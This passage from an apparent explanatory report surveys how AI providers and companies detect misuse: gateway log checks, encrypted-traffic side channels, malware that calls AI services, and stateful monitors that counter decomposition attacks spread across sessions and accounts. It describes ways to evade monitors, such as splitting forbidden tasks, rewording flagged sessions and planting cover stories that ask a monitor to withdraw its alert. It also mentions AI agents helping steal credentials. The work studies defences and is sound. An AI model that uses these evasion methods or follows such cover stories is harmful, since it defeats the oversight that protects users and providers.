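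A check on traffic volume alone would have missed server D, because its 0.4 MB is smaller than the gateway's normal overhead. The traffic stands out only because of its source. A server that contacts an AI provider every 15 minutes may be running a forgotten test or malware.

Checking only the source can also fail. Suppose an administrator runs a private script on the gateway machine that sends requests to the provider without using the gateway software. The flow log shows the expected source, and the only sign of trouble is that the machine sent, say, 30 MB when the gateway logged 11 MB.

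Some mismatches are harmless. A gateway may block a request, or answer it from a stored copy of an earlier reply, leaving a request in its log that it never forwarded to the provider. Several laptops may share one address behind a router, or an address may pass between devices overnight. The investigator needs a record of which device held which address, and a few weeks of ordinary traffic to learn how much overhead is normal.

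Even if the two logs agree perfectly, some of laptop A's 300 logged requests may have had a forbidden purpose.

### What packet sizes and timing reveal

Chatbots usually stream their answers. The model generates a reply one token at a time, and the service sends each token, or a small group of them, as soon as it is ready. The encryption hides the text but preserves its length, apart from a constant:

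size of encrypted data = size of original data + constant

A reply therefore produces a sequence of sizes and pauses that depends partly on its words. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this sequence reveals the topic of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They put each version 100 times to each of 28 commercially available models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and pauses in the encrypted replies, and kept 20 versions of the question aside for testing.

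Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% here. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Sizes alone were enough to exceed 97% for most of those 17. The lowest scores, 71% to 78%, were for Amazon's two Nova models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5. Scores for Google's Gemini models were 82% to 84%.

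Almost half of the conversations in this data were about money laundering. Such conversations would be rare on a real network, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the classifier's precision for 10,000 unrelated conversations to each one on the target topic. When the classifier had to find only 20% of the target conversations, precision stayed at 100% for the same 17 models. When it had to find 50%, precision stayed at 100% for eight of them but fell sharply for the other nine, for example to 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and 0.2% for one version of Llama 4.

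These projections rest on very few errors. The 10.5% is what a single false alarm would produce if the test set held a fifth of the unrelated conversations, or about 2,343. One false alarm in 2,343 is a false positive rate of 0.0427%. Applied to 10,000 unrelated conversations, that rate gives 4.27 false alarms for every half a target conversation found:

precision = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5%

On this reading, one conversation accounts for the difference between 100% and 10.5%. Even with no false alarms in 2,343 cases, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.13% (at 95% confidence), which would make precision at 20% recall about 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the results conservatively. They also found that more training data improved the classifiers. They didn't test longer conversations, which might reveal more.

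A company also couldn't use the classifier to distinguish criminals from legitimate users, because it identifies only the topic. All 100 target questions concern the law on money laundering, and an insurance company's compliance officer has good reason to ask them. McDonald and Bar Or present the technique as a threat to privacy, and it seems much better suited to surveillance of people who discuss a particular topic than to detecting misuse.

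Some providers have made this harder since McDonald and Bar Or began notifying them in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had responded by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while others declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to streamed replies, as Cloudflare did after earlier research on token lengths.

| Countermeasure | Model tested | Score before | Score after |
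|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's service | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding dummy packets | GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's service | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The countermeasures were unusually ineffective on GPT-4o mini, and grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models tested. Dummy packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, even though the score remains high. They collected their results before the providers deployed fixes, so the headline scores do not reliably show what an observer could infer from those services now.

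Similar data may show which AI agent somebody is using. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a method that divides the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent into short time slices and learns each agent's pattern. This is compatible with the result on behavioural twins, because the method uses far more detail than whether a program has a connection and runs commands. But it relies on requests chosen to bring out each agent's distinctive behaviour, since arbitrary requests often lead to generic exchanges. An agent used for routine letters may therefore be harder to identify.

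Sohail looked for a cruder pattern, regular timing. Malware on an infected computer often contacts its controller at regular intervals, and network monitoring tools can score connections for this regularity. All the simulated agents scored zero, but so did the simulated malware, because the one-minute tests produced too few connections for the tool to calculate a score. Sohail attributes the agents' zeros to their irregular pauses between requests, but one agent with highly regular timing also scored zero. The test therefore doesn't show whether timing can separate agents from malware.

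### Malware that calls AI services

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders investigated attackers who had been inside an organisation's systems for several months. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes a program the responders found there. The attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, and the program collected them, ran them on the infected computer and put the encrypted results back in the account.

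SesameOp did not use a model's answers, so it misused an AI provider's service more than AI itself. A content classifier would have had no readable text to classify. The program also carried its own API key, which would keep its activity out of the log of any gateway it bypassed. A firewall could have recorded the connection, but the destination was a service that many companies use every day.

The investigators found SesameOp by examining files. After discovering that the attackers had tampered with several of Microsoft's Visual Studio programming tools, they searched for others that loaded unusual libraries, and one of the files they found led them to SesameOp. OpenAI then disabled the key and the account.

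Microsoft also published a search that other companies can run. For each program that contacts OpenAI's API, it counts the connections, devices and days involved. A system utility that contacts OpenAI every day needs an explanation, while an approved writing assistant does not. The search depends on records from the devices because a firewall's flow log doesn't record which program made a connection.

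Other malware does use a model's answers. In November 2025, Google reported on PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that queried the Gemini model for ways to rewrite the program's own code, probably to avoid antivirus software. It was unfinished and showed no ability to compromise a device. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar program, HONESTCUE, which requests source code from Gemini and runs the result in memory without leaving that code on the disk. The group thinks this design is meant to undermine both network detection and file analysis.

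HONESTCUE's prompts read like ordinary programming requests, and the group thinks they would be unlikely to seem malicious out of context. Here again a permitted request serves a forbidden purpose, but this time a program sends it. The analysts had the malware itself, in many slightly different versions. A single user had submitted samples to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, possibly to see whether those products would catch them. The analysts suspect that one person or a small group was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

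In its May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group examined PROMPTSPY, an Android program that the security company ESET first identified. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. Its operators can remotely replace its Gemini key and the address of its control server, so blocking one key or address may stop it only briefly.

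The destination of a connection can also be misleading. According to Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection*, the Russian group APT28 used a program called PromptSteal to get Windows commands from a model through Hugging Face, a site where developers download and run models for legitimate work. QuietVault, which steals developers' credentials, uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. Its requests come from a familiar program and might even go through the company's gateway in the victim's name, in which case reconciliation would find no discrepancy.

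Attackers can also send traffic from a trusted source. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and ran AI agents from there. The agents helped steal thousands of credentials from third parties in less than six hours, and the attack traffic came from the organisation's legitimate addresses.

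Several discoveries came from the attackers' carelessness. Google's analysts found an exposed server with a framework for managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports another exposed server, with an AI system that studied software updates for the flaws they fixed and attacked computers that had not yet installed them. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, Google said that automated attack tools can generate recognisable traffic, but this refers to the traffic of the attack, not the connection to a model. For malware that calls an AI model, flow logs currently look more useful after a discovery, when investigators want to know which other machines contacted the same service.

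### How much workplace AI use is unsanctioned?

Most AI traffic that bypasses a gateway probably comes from employees trying to do their jobs, not from malware. Canale and Soulis collected the best-known figures on unapproved AI use, most of which come from companies that sell AI or security products.

In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of those who used AI said they brought their own tools to work. Microsoft sells AI to employers, so it benefits from the impression that staff will use it anyway. Bringing a tool also isn't misuse if the employer has no rule against it. In a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people, 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. The survey also found that 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI, so the true share may be higher.

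In IBM's 2025 study of organisations that had suffered a data breach, one in five reported a breach that involved unapproved AI, and only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use. The one-in-five figure doesn't apply to organisations in general, because the study covered only those that had been breached.

Another vendor examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had installed at least one server that connects AI agents to tools. Inspection is better evidence than self-reporting, but developers are not typical employees, and some presumably had permission to install these servers. The same vendor claims that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI footprint, but it has a commercial interest in that claim.

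None of these figures comes from matching network traffic with gateway logs. A company could produce its own figure by repeating the reconciliation above for a month, but the result would depend heavily on whether it measured data or counted laptops. On the invented day, 79% of the data sent to the AI provider bypassed the gateway, but it all came from one of the three laptops. The share of data is more relevant to the risk of a leak, and the share of laptops to how common bypassing the gateway is among staff.

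Either number would probably be too low. Besides local models and phones on mobile networks, the comparison misses relays with unfamiliar names and laptops used at home that don't connect through the company's network. Checking the software on company computers would find some of this use, but it would intrude somewhat on employees' privacy.

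## What do one user's records show when read over time?

Network traffic can show that somebody used an AI service, but rarely what for. The provider has the text of the requests, and so does a company gateway that logs content. As long as they keep the text, they can read one user's requests together instead of one at a time. Researchers use the term "stateful monitoring" for judging a request together with stored evidence from earlier sessions or other accounts.

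### Auditing usage before chatbots

The idea of looking for misuse in usage records predates ChatGPT. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) considered companies that sold access to ready-made models for tasks such as recognising objects or faces. The same object-recognition service could help run a warehouse or a video surveillance system, and a single image might not show which. But providers charged by the request, so they already had some record of every customer's use.

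Javadi and colleagues proposed a system with two main components. The audit informer gathers the time, size and network address of each request, its inputs and outputs, by-products such as numerical descriptions of faces, and profiles of typical use. The misuse detector searches this data for warning signs. Some signs point to known risks. A customer who analyses huge numbers of different faces may be watching a population, and one who keeps searching for the same face may be tracking a person. Other signs are unusual behaviour, such as a customer suddenly using face recognition far more than before, or using it in a way no other customer does.

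The proposal included no experiment, and Javadi and colleagues regarded a warning sign as a reason to investigate, not as proof. They also noted that a provider might prefer not to look for misuse, because European law protected some online services from liability for illegal activity they didn't know about.

Most of these signs depend on volume, so they are suited to detecting mass surveillance. A user who needs only a dozen answers from a language model won't stand out by volume, so the monitor has to examine what the requests and answers contain.

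### Why decomposition defeats a judge of single requests

Decomposition, or splitting up a forbidden task, often involves two models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong commercial model with them. The weak model splits the task, the strong model answers the parts, and the weak model combines the answers, so the strong model's provider never receives the whole task.

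Innocent people also ask for the parts into which an attacker splits a harmful task. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that blocking such a request may harm an ordinary user, while allowing it may give an attacker a necessary piece. A better classifier of single requests can't resolve this, for the same reason that no analysis of the gateway's log could separate the honest clerk from the dishonest one. Reading a whole session doesn't help if the attacker asks for each part in a new session, because the model starts each one with an empty context while the attacker keeps the earlier answers.

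Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much attackers gain by using separate sessions. They gave nine commercial models the parts of two forbidden projects, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary device, and counted a run as successful if the combined output earned at least half the points on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when all the parts were in one prompt, 26% when they were in successive turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. Refusals accounted for fewer of the failures in separate sessions. The effect varied greatly between models, and splitting the task made no meaningful difference for two of the nine. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that the 50% pass mark is a convention and that another mark would change the rates.

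Brown and colleagues found a larger effect with 50 difficult multiple-choice biology questions, chosen because well-guarded models refuse them and weak models get them wrong. GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. With decomposition, the attacker answered 50.6% correctly. The weak model alone, which is the fairer comparison, scored about as well as guessing.

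### From suspicious requests to suspicious users

Brown and colleagues also tested detection, using a set of tools and data called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. The harmful examples were fragments of questions that well-guarded models refuse, and the innocent ones were fragments of questions that the same models answer, taken from an existing test.

They scored each detector by AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It is also the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. (McDonald and Bar Or's scores for recognising topics in encrypted traffic came from a different curve, precision against recall.)

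Suppose a detector gives three harmful requests suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four innocent ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 (invented figures). There are 12 ways to pair a harmful request with an innocent one. The first harmful request outscores all four innocent ones, the second outscores three and the third outscores two. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

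| Detector | What it judged | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, off the shelf | One jailbreak prompt | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 3, off the shelf | One decomposed request | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on the attack | One jailbreak prompt | 0.89 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on the attack | One decomposed request | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on the attack | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
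| Llama 3 70B | One decomposed request | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

Llama Guard is a small model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer something it would normally refuse, often have conspicuous wording. Decomposed requests don't, and without further training Llama Guard did little better than chance on them. Further training helped, but it used examples of the same attack used in the test, which a real provider might not have.

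Brown and colleagues' method scores every request as it arrives and keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious ones, however old. A second model then classifies the user as harmful or not based on that list. If a monitor checks only recent requests, an attacker can send enough harmless filler to push the harmful ones out of the window. Ordinary filler can't displace a harmful request from Brown and colleagues' list unless it looks more suspicious. The method therefore relies on the fragments still looking slightly worse than most innocent requests. That assumption fits the 0.76 but may not hold for a more careful attacker.

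The list greatly helped the larger model but barely helped the smaller one, so a monitoring system has to recognise how requests fit together as well as store them.

Filler still caused many false alarms. In tests where between one in 10 and one in 4,000 of an attacker's requests were harmful, catching 90% of attackers meant a precision of 13% to 19%, so more than four in five flagged users were innocent. Precision depends on how many of the simulated users were attackers, so a real service would get a different figure, probably lower.

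An AUC of 0.86 sounds better than that because it averages over thresholds that no large provider would use. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of harmful and innocent users followed two bell curves of equal width. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector with this AUC would then catch about 21% of attackers, and one with an AUC of 0.76 would catch about 9%.

### Why more context can dilute the signal

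*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests whether, if judging 30 requests is better than judging one, judging all of them is better still. It uses 54 simulated scenarios about companies' AI agents, such as a customer support assistant, each with a written policy. In 26 scenarios, an attack on the agent or through it was spread over several sessions among innocent ones. Another 14 contained ordinary work, and the remaining 14 contained innocent work that resembled an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals.

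Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records in three ways. In the first, it judged each session alone, and one suspicious session was enough to flag the scenario. In the second, it read the full log in order and gave a single verdict. In the third, it read a selected list of up to 50 entries, which a separate program had ranked by how much they stood out.

In the original version of the attacks, every attack included at least one session that looked bad in isolation. For the second version, another model reworded each session that the per-session judge had flagged, keeping details such as file paths and web addresses, until the judge passed it or six attempts had failed. The judge eventually passed 90 of the 113 reworded sessions, which left 12 attacks in which it flagged no session.

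| What the model read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Selected list | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The drop from 26 to 14 is unsurprising, because the rewriter worked against that same judge. The full log's drop to 13 is more informative, because nobody had tuned the new wording against a reader of the full log. That reader still often accepted the cover stories, such as the claim that a session was part of an authorised test.

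The full-log reader also missed six attacks in which the per-session judge flagged at least one session. Even the longest log took up only about 15% of the text the model could read at once, so the logs weren't too long to fit. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, meaning that when most sessions in a log look like authorised work, the whole log looks like routine business with a few oddities, and the model bases its single verdict on that overall impression.

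This is consistent with the mathematical limit on detection described earlier. The full log contains everything in each session, so an ideal reader of the log would do at least as well as an ideal reader of single sessions. The loss in detection comes from how a real model weighs a large amount of text.

Judging sessions separately avoids dilution, but it creates more chances for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of innocent sessions (an invented rate), the chance of at least one false alarm over 25 such sessions would be 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. This may be why the per-session judge raised so many false alarms.

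A company could also run both simpler methods and act if either one flags a scenario. Together they caught 19 of the 26 reworded attacks, as many as the selected list, but they would have raised at least 12 false alarms in 28 innocent scenarios, compared with three for the list.

Azarafrooz advises treating every number as evidence of a difference's direction, not its size, because there were so few scenarios. The comparison between the list and the full log is a little stronger than it looks from the totals, because both were tested on the same attacks. The list caught seven reworded attacks that the full log missed, and the full log caught one that the list missed. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

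It is less certain that selection caused the improvement. The attack scenarios contained only 22 to 40 messages each, so a 50-entry list may have had room for every message in a scenario. The program also merged similar entries and sorted them by rank, and the model received instructions adapted to the list. Any of these changes might have helped.

Using a model to read stored text creates another risk, because the attacker wrote some of that text. In a last message, the attacker might claim that the earlier sessions were an authorised security drill and ask the model to withdraw its alert. Azarafrooz's scoring treats a withdrawn alert as a missed attack. In practice, a monitor should likewise treat such a message as more evidence rather than as an instruction.

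### Counting what a user has obtained

Brown and colleagues' list and Azarafrooz's both require choosing which requests matter before knowing what the attacker will ask for next. Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, instead keeps a running inventory of what the user has obtained. It examines the model's answers rather than the user's requests, because a user can easily lie about the reason for a request but still needs a useful answer.

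1. Experts choose the attacks to look for and list the components that each one requires.
2. After each session, a language model reads the answers and marks each component as supplied (1) or not (0). The result is a row of ones and zeros, called a binary vector.
3. The system combines the user's vectors with a bitwise OR, which puts a 1 in any position where at least one vector has a 1.
4. It compares this inventory with the list for each attack and flags the user if the share of components reaches a set threshold.

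As a harmless example, suppose the "attack" is a birthday cake with five components: a sponge recipe, an icing recipe, oven timings, a candle arrangement and a greeting. The threshold is 80%.

| Session | What the answers supplied | Vector | Inventory so far | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sponge recipe | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 20% |
| 2 | Help with a tax form | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 20% |
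| 3 | Icing recipe and greeting | 0 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 | 60% |
| 4 | Sponge recipe again | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 1 | 60% |
| 5 | Oven timings | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 1 | 80% |

The system flags the user after session 5. The tax form and the repeated recipe changed nothing, so filler and repetition can't remove earlier evidence. An investigator can easily check the alert, because it lists which four of the five components the user has and which sessions supplied them.

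Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a per-session detector and a compression detector, which keeps the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the listed attacks and judges them together. All three used the same model and expert lists. The test had 336 scenarios, and the innocent ones came from real ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. The counts below assume an even split of 168 attacks and 168 innocent scenarios, which fits the published percentages.

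| Detector | Recall | Precision | Attacks caught (of 168) | False alarms (of 168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | 44.6% | 96.2% | 75 | 3 |
| Compression | 72.0% | 94.5% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 126 | 6 |

The per-session detector missed more than half of the attacks, which supports keeping some memory across sessions. The results are weak evidence for Magnet's particular kind of memory, since it caught only five more attacks than compression and raised one fewer false alarm.

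Adding innocent sessions barely affected any of the three detectors, although Isak and Dressman had expected it to hurt compression. Copying the messages of one attack session 25 times had a larger effect. The compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies took up places on its list. Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%. Magnet's bitwise OR ignores duplicates, so this drop must come from the model that fills in the vectors or from chance.

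The precision is high because the test was split evenly between attacks and innocent scenarios. Magnet raised six false alarms in 168 innocent scenarios, a false positive rate of 3.6%. At the rates in the test, on a hypothetical service with 100,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers, it would catch 75 attackers and flag about 3,570 innocent users, a precision of about 2%. The false positive rate for ordinary users may be lower, because some of the "innocent" scenarios were failed attacks that a provider would probably want to know about.

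It may also be higher, because the inventory never shrinks. Suppose each of the five components appears in 1% of an ordinary user's sessions, independently of the others (again an invented rate). The chance that the user has accumulated at least four of them is about 0.5% after 20 sessions and about 40% after 100. A professional baker would reach four much sooner. Letting old components expire would reduce this problem, but would also help a patient attacker.

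Magnet can only find attacks that experts have listed. Isak and Dressman compare this with signature-based detection, in which antivirus software looks for known patterns, and leave the discovery of unlisted attacks to future work. The list must describe an attack's components at the right level of detail. Descriptions that are too general will match many innocent users, and if they are too specific, an attacker can use a substitute. The tests covered only two kinds of attack, and the researchers knew the components of both in advance, so the results don't show how well Magnet would work against a plan its experts hadn't foreseen.

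### When should the alarm sound?

Most of these tests measure whether a detector raises an alarm, but not whether it does so at a useful moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured both on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents. For each harmful transcript, it defined a harm window that begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when the agent carries out the attacker's overall goal. An alarm before the window may stop legitimate work, and one after it is too late to prevent the harm.

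The results qualify the claim that decomposition defeats a monitor that judges single steps, because such a monitor still caught most of the attacks. It read only the agent's latest message, judged the action in it, and reached an AUC of 0.90. At a false positive rate of no more than 10%, it caught 78% of the decomposition attacks. A monitor that read the whole conversation so far reached an AUC of 0.96 and caught 96% of the attacks at the same limit.

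These scores are much higher than Brown and colleagues' 0.60, but the task was easier. The monitors judged an agent's actions, such as sending an email with stolen data, rather than an isolated question. Every step was also in one conversation, so the monitors didn't have to link separate sessions. The results therefore don't contradict the findings of Azarafrooz and of Isak and Dressman about memory across sessions. But the benchmark suggests that a provider whose model acts as an agent may see more in a single step than one whose model only answers questions.

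Timing was much worse. The best monitor placed its first alarm inside the harm window in only 50% of decomposition attacks, and most of the other alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps. That monitor called the same model twice, first to quote the relevant passages and then to score the quotes, which gives some further support for selecting evidence before judging it. The 50% figure is optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm threshold on the same data they used to measure timing. Setting it on separate data lowered the timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

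An early alarm is less of a problem if its purpose is to start an investigation. The same applies to alarms about failed attempts. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refused just as the harm would have begun. In most cases, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. The benchmark counts these alarms as errors because the agent did nothing harmful, but a provider looking for people who misuse its service might well want to know about the attempt.

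The benchmark also supports Isak and Dressman's decision to look at what the model produces. Its attacks included prompt injection, which hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. A monitor told to judge the intent of the tasks in the conversation scored 0.52 on these attacks, about the same as guessing. When told to judge the agent's actions instead, it scored 0.985 on the same text.

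### One account may not be one person

Brown and colleagues assume that a provider can link all of an attacker's requests through one stable identifier, normally an account, as do Isak and Dressman. Sun and colleagues accept that a monitor can stop a task split across requests if it groups all of those requests correctly, but grouping can fail in two ways.

One history can combine several people's records. If the whole insurance company shares one credential, for example, the provider has a single record for hundreds of people. If the provider used Magnet, the inventory would combine everything any employee had ever obtained, and the company might pass the threshold for an attack that nobody was planning. The gateway is better placed to keep individual histories, provided each employee has a separate key.

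One person's requests can also be split across several histories. An employee who sends half of a forbidden task through the gateway and the other half through a personal account leaves an incomplete record in both places. Attackers can do the same with several accounts at one provider. Brown and colleagues note that opening and paying for extra accounts takes effort and may itself look unusual, but none of the per-user detectors described here can combine evidence from accounts that the provider hasn't linked.

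## How is misuse spread over many accounts or companies found?

A provider can connect separate accounts by looking for details they share, such as a bank card, or for similar requests across accounts. Both methods are harder when an actor buys access through a reseller, and harder still when the actor uses several providers.

### Signals that link accounts

Every account leaves records besides the text of its requests. The provider knows how the customer paid, which network addresses the requests came from, and the metadata sent with each request, such as the software's name and version.

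| Signal | What suggests a link | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The same card pays for several accounts | An employer or parent pays for several people |
| Network address | Requests come from the same address | An office or university shares one address |
| Request metadata | Accounts share unusual software details | Many people use the same tool |
| Timing | Accounts start, stop and change task together | Scheduled jobs, or ordinary office hours |
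| Prompt structure | The same template recurs with small changes | People copied a popular template |
| Sign-up | Many new accounts appear at once | A teacher asks a class to register |

One matching signal is weak evidence because a large provider has so many pairs of accounts to compare. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts had a one-in-a-million chance of matching on some signal (an invented rate), about 500,000 pairs would match by accident. If the provider required matches on two such signals, and the signals were independent, it would expect an average of about 0.5 accidental matches. But real signals are rarely independent. Colleagues may share an address, a company card and working hours, so their accounts can match on all three signals just because they work together.

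If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, an investigator may treat all three as one group even though A and C have nothing in common. Following such links can lead from one known fraudulent account to a whole network, but a single misleading link, such as a university's address, can pull thousands of students into an investigation.

### The model-copying case of February 2026

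The largest published example of account linking concerns distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's terms forbid this, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

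| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
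| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

The totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account, over a period that Anthropic didn't state. A busy programmer could produce that many, so a limit on each account's volume might not have exposed the campaigns. The average was higher for Moonshot, to which Anthropic attributed only "hundreds" of accounts, which implies more than 3,400 exchanges each.

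Reading single prompts would not have helped much either. Anthropic's example prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which is an ordinary request. The prompt looked suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, aimed at the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic thought the synchronised timing showed that someone was spreading the work across accounts to speed it up and avoid detection. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to notice.

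Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from proxy services that resell Claude and other models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. If those accounts are among the 24,000, that network ran over four-fifths of them. Banning an account achieved little because the network replaced it.

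All of this comes from Anthropic, an interested party that competes with the three companies and argues in the same post for restrictions on chip exports to China. The post includes no account-level data that an outsider could check, and it doesn't name the industry partners who, in some cases, had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic's records could show directly that thousands of accounts acted together. Identifying the companies requires more inference, and concluding that they used the answers for training requires still more.

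No outside party appears to have verified the February figures. Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress, but OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) described a sceptical reception, partly because Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it downloaded their books from pirate libraries. That is a fair complaint about double standards, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts were coordinated.

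DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba didn't answer when CNBC asked them about Anthropic's accusations later in 2026, according to *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. China's Ministry of Commerce responded that summer to a separate accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. The ministry said the American claims lacked evidence and pointed to how soon Chinese models had followed American ones, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. A short interval leaves less time for copying, but it doesn't rule out copying from an earlier model. The ministry didn't address the February account figures.

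The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes further accusations Anthropic made in September. Anthropic claimed that Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as its own. Moonshot allegedly forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is true, repeated prompt structure is a much weaker signal, because the prompts came from real people with ordinary questions. The provider then has to rely more on payments, addresses and timing.

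Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%. The accuracy of that figure depends on how well undetected copying is estimated, since copying that moved to undetected accounts would look like a reduction. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, told CNBC that stopping such copying completely was very hard but that slowing it was worthwhile.

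### Linking requests by their content

Account signals fail if every account has its own card, address and schedule. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to link requests by what they contain. (Davis Brown also led the earlier work on keeping a list of each user's most suspicious requests.)

The team first built an attack to test against. A supervising model divided a hacking exercise among agents in separate accounts, with each part described as routine engineering. A relatively weak supervisor solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but 37% to 40% with help from agents based on GPT-5.2. A stronger supervisor, GLM-5, solved 90% with or without disguised help. Splitting a task therefore mainly helps an attacker whose own model is much weaker than the provider's.

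A standard monitor, which reads one agent's conversation at a time, caught nearly all the attacks that split a task within one conversation but only about a fifth of those that spread it across accounts.

The new monitor handles each request in six steps:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
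3. **Assign.** The system compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster of requests, which may come from any account. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. **Accumulate.** The cluster stores the request and its score, removes duplicates and ranks its entries by suspicion.
5. **Escalate.** The system calls a second monitor if the request itself looks fairly suspicious, or if the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a set threshold.
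6. **Judge.** The second monitor, a language model, reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries and allows or refuses it. Its instructions treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one.

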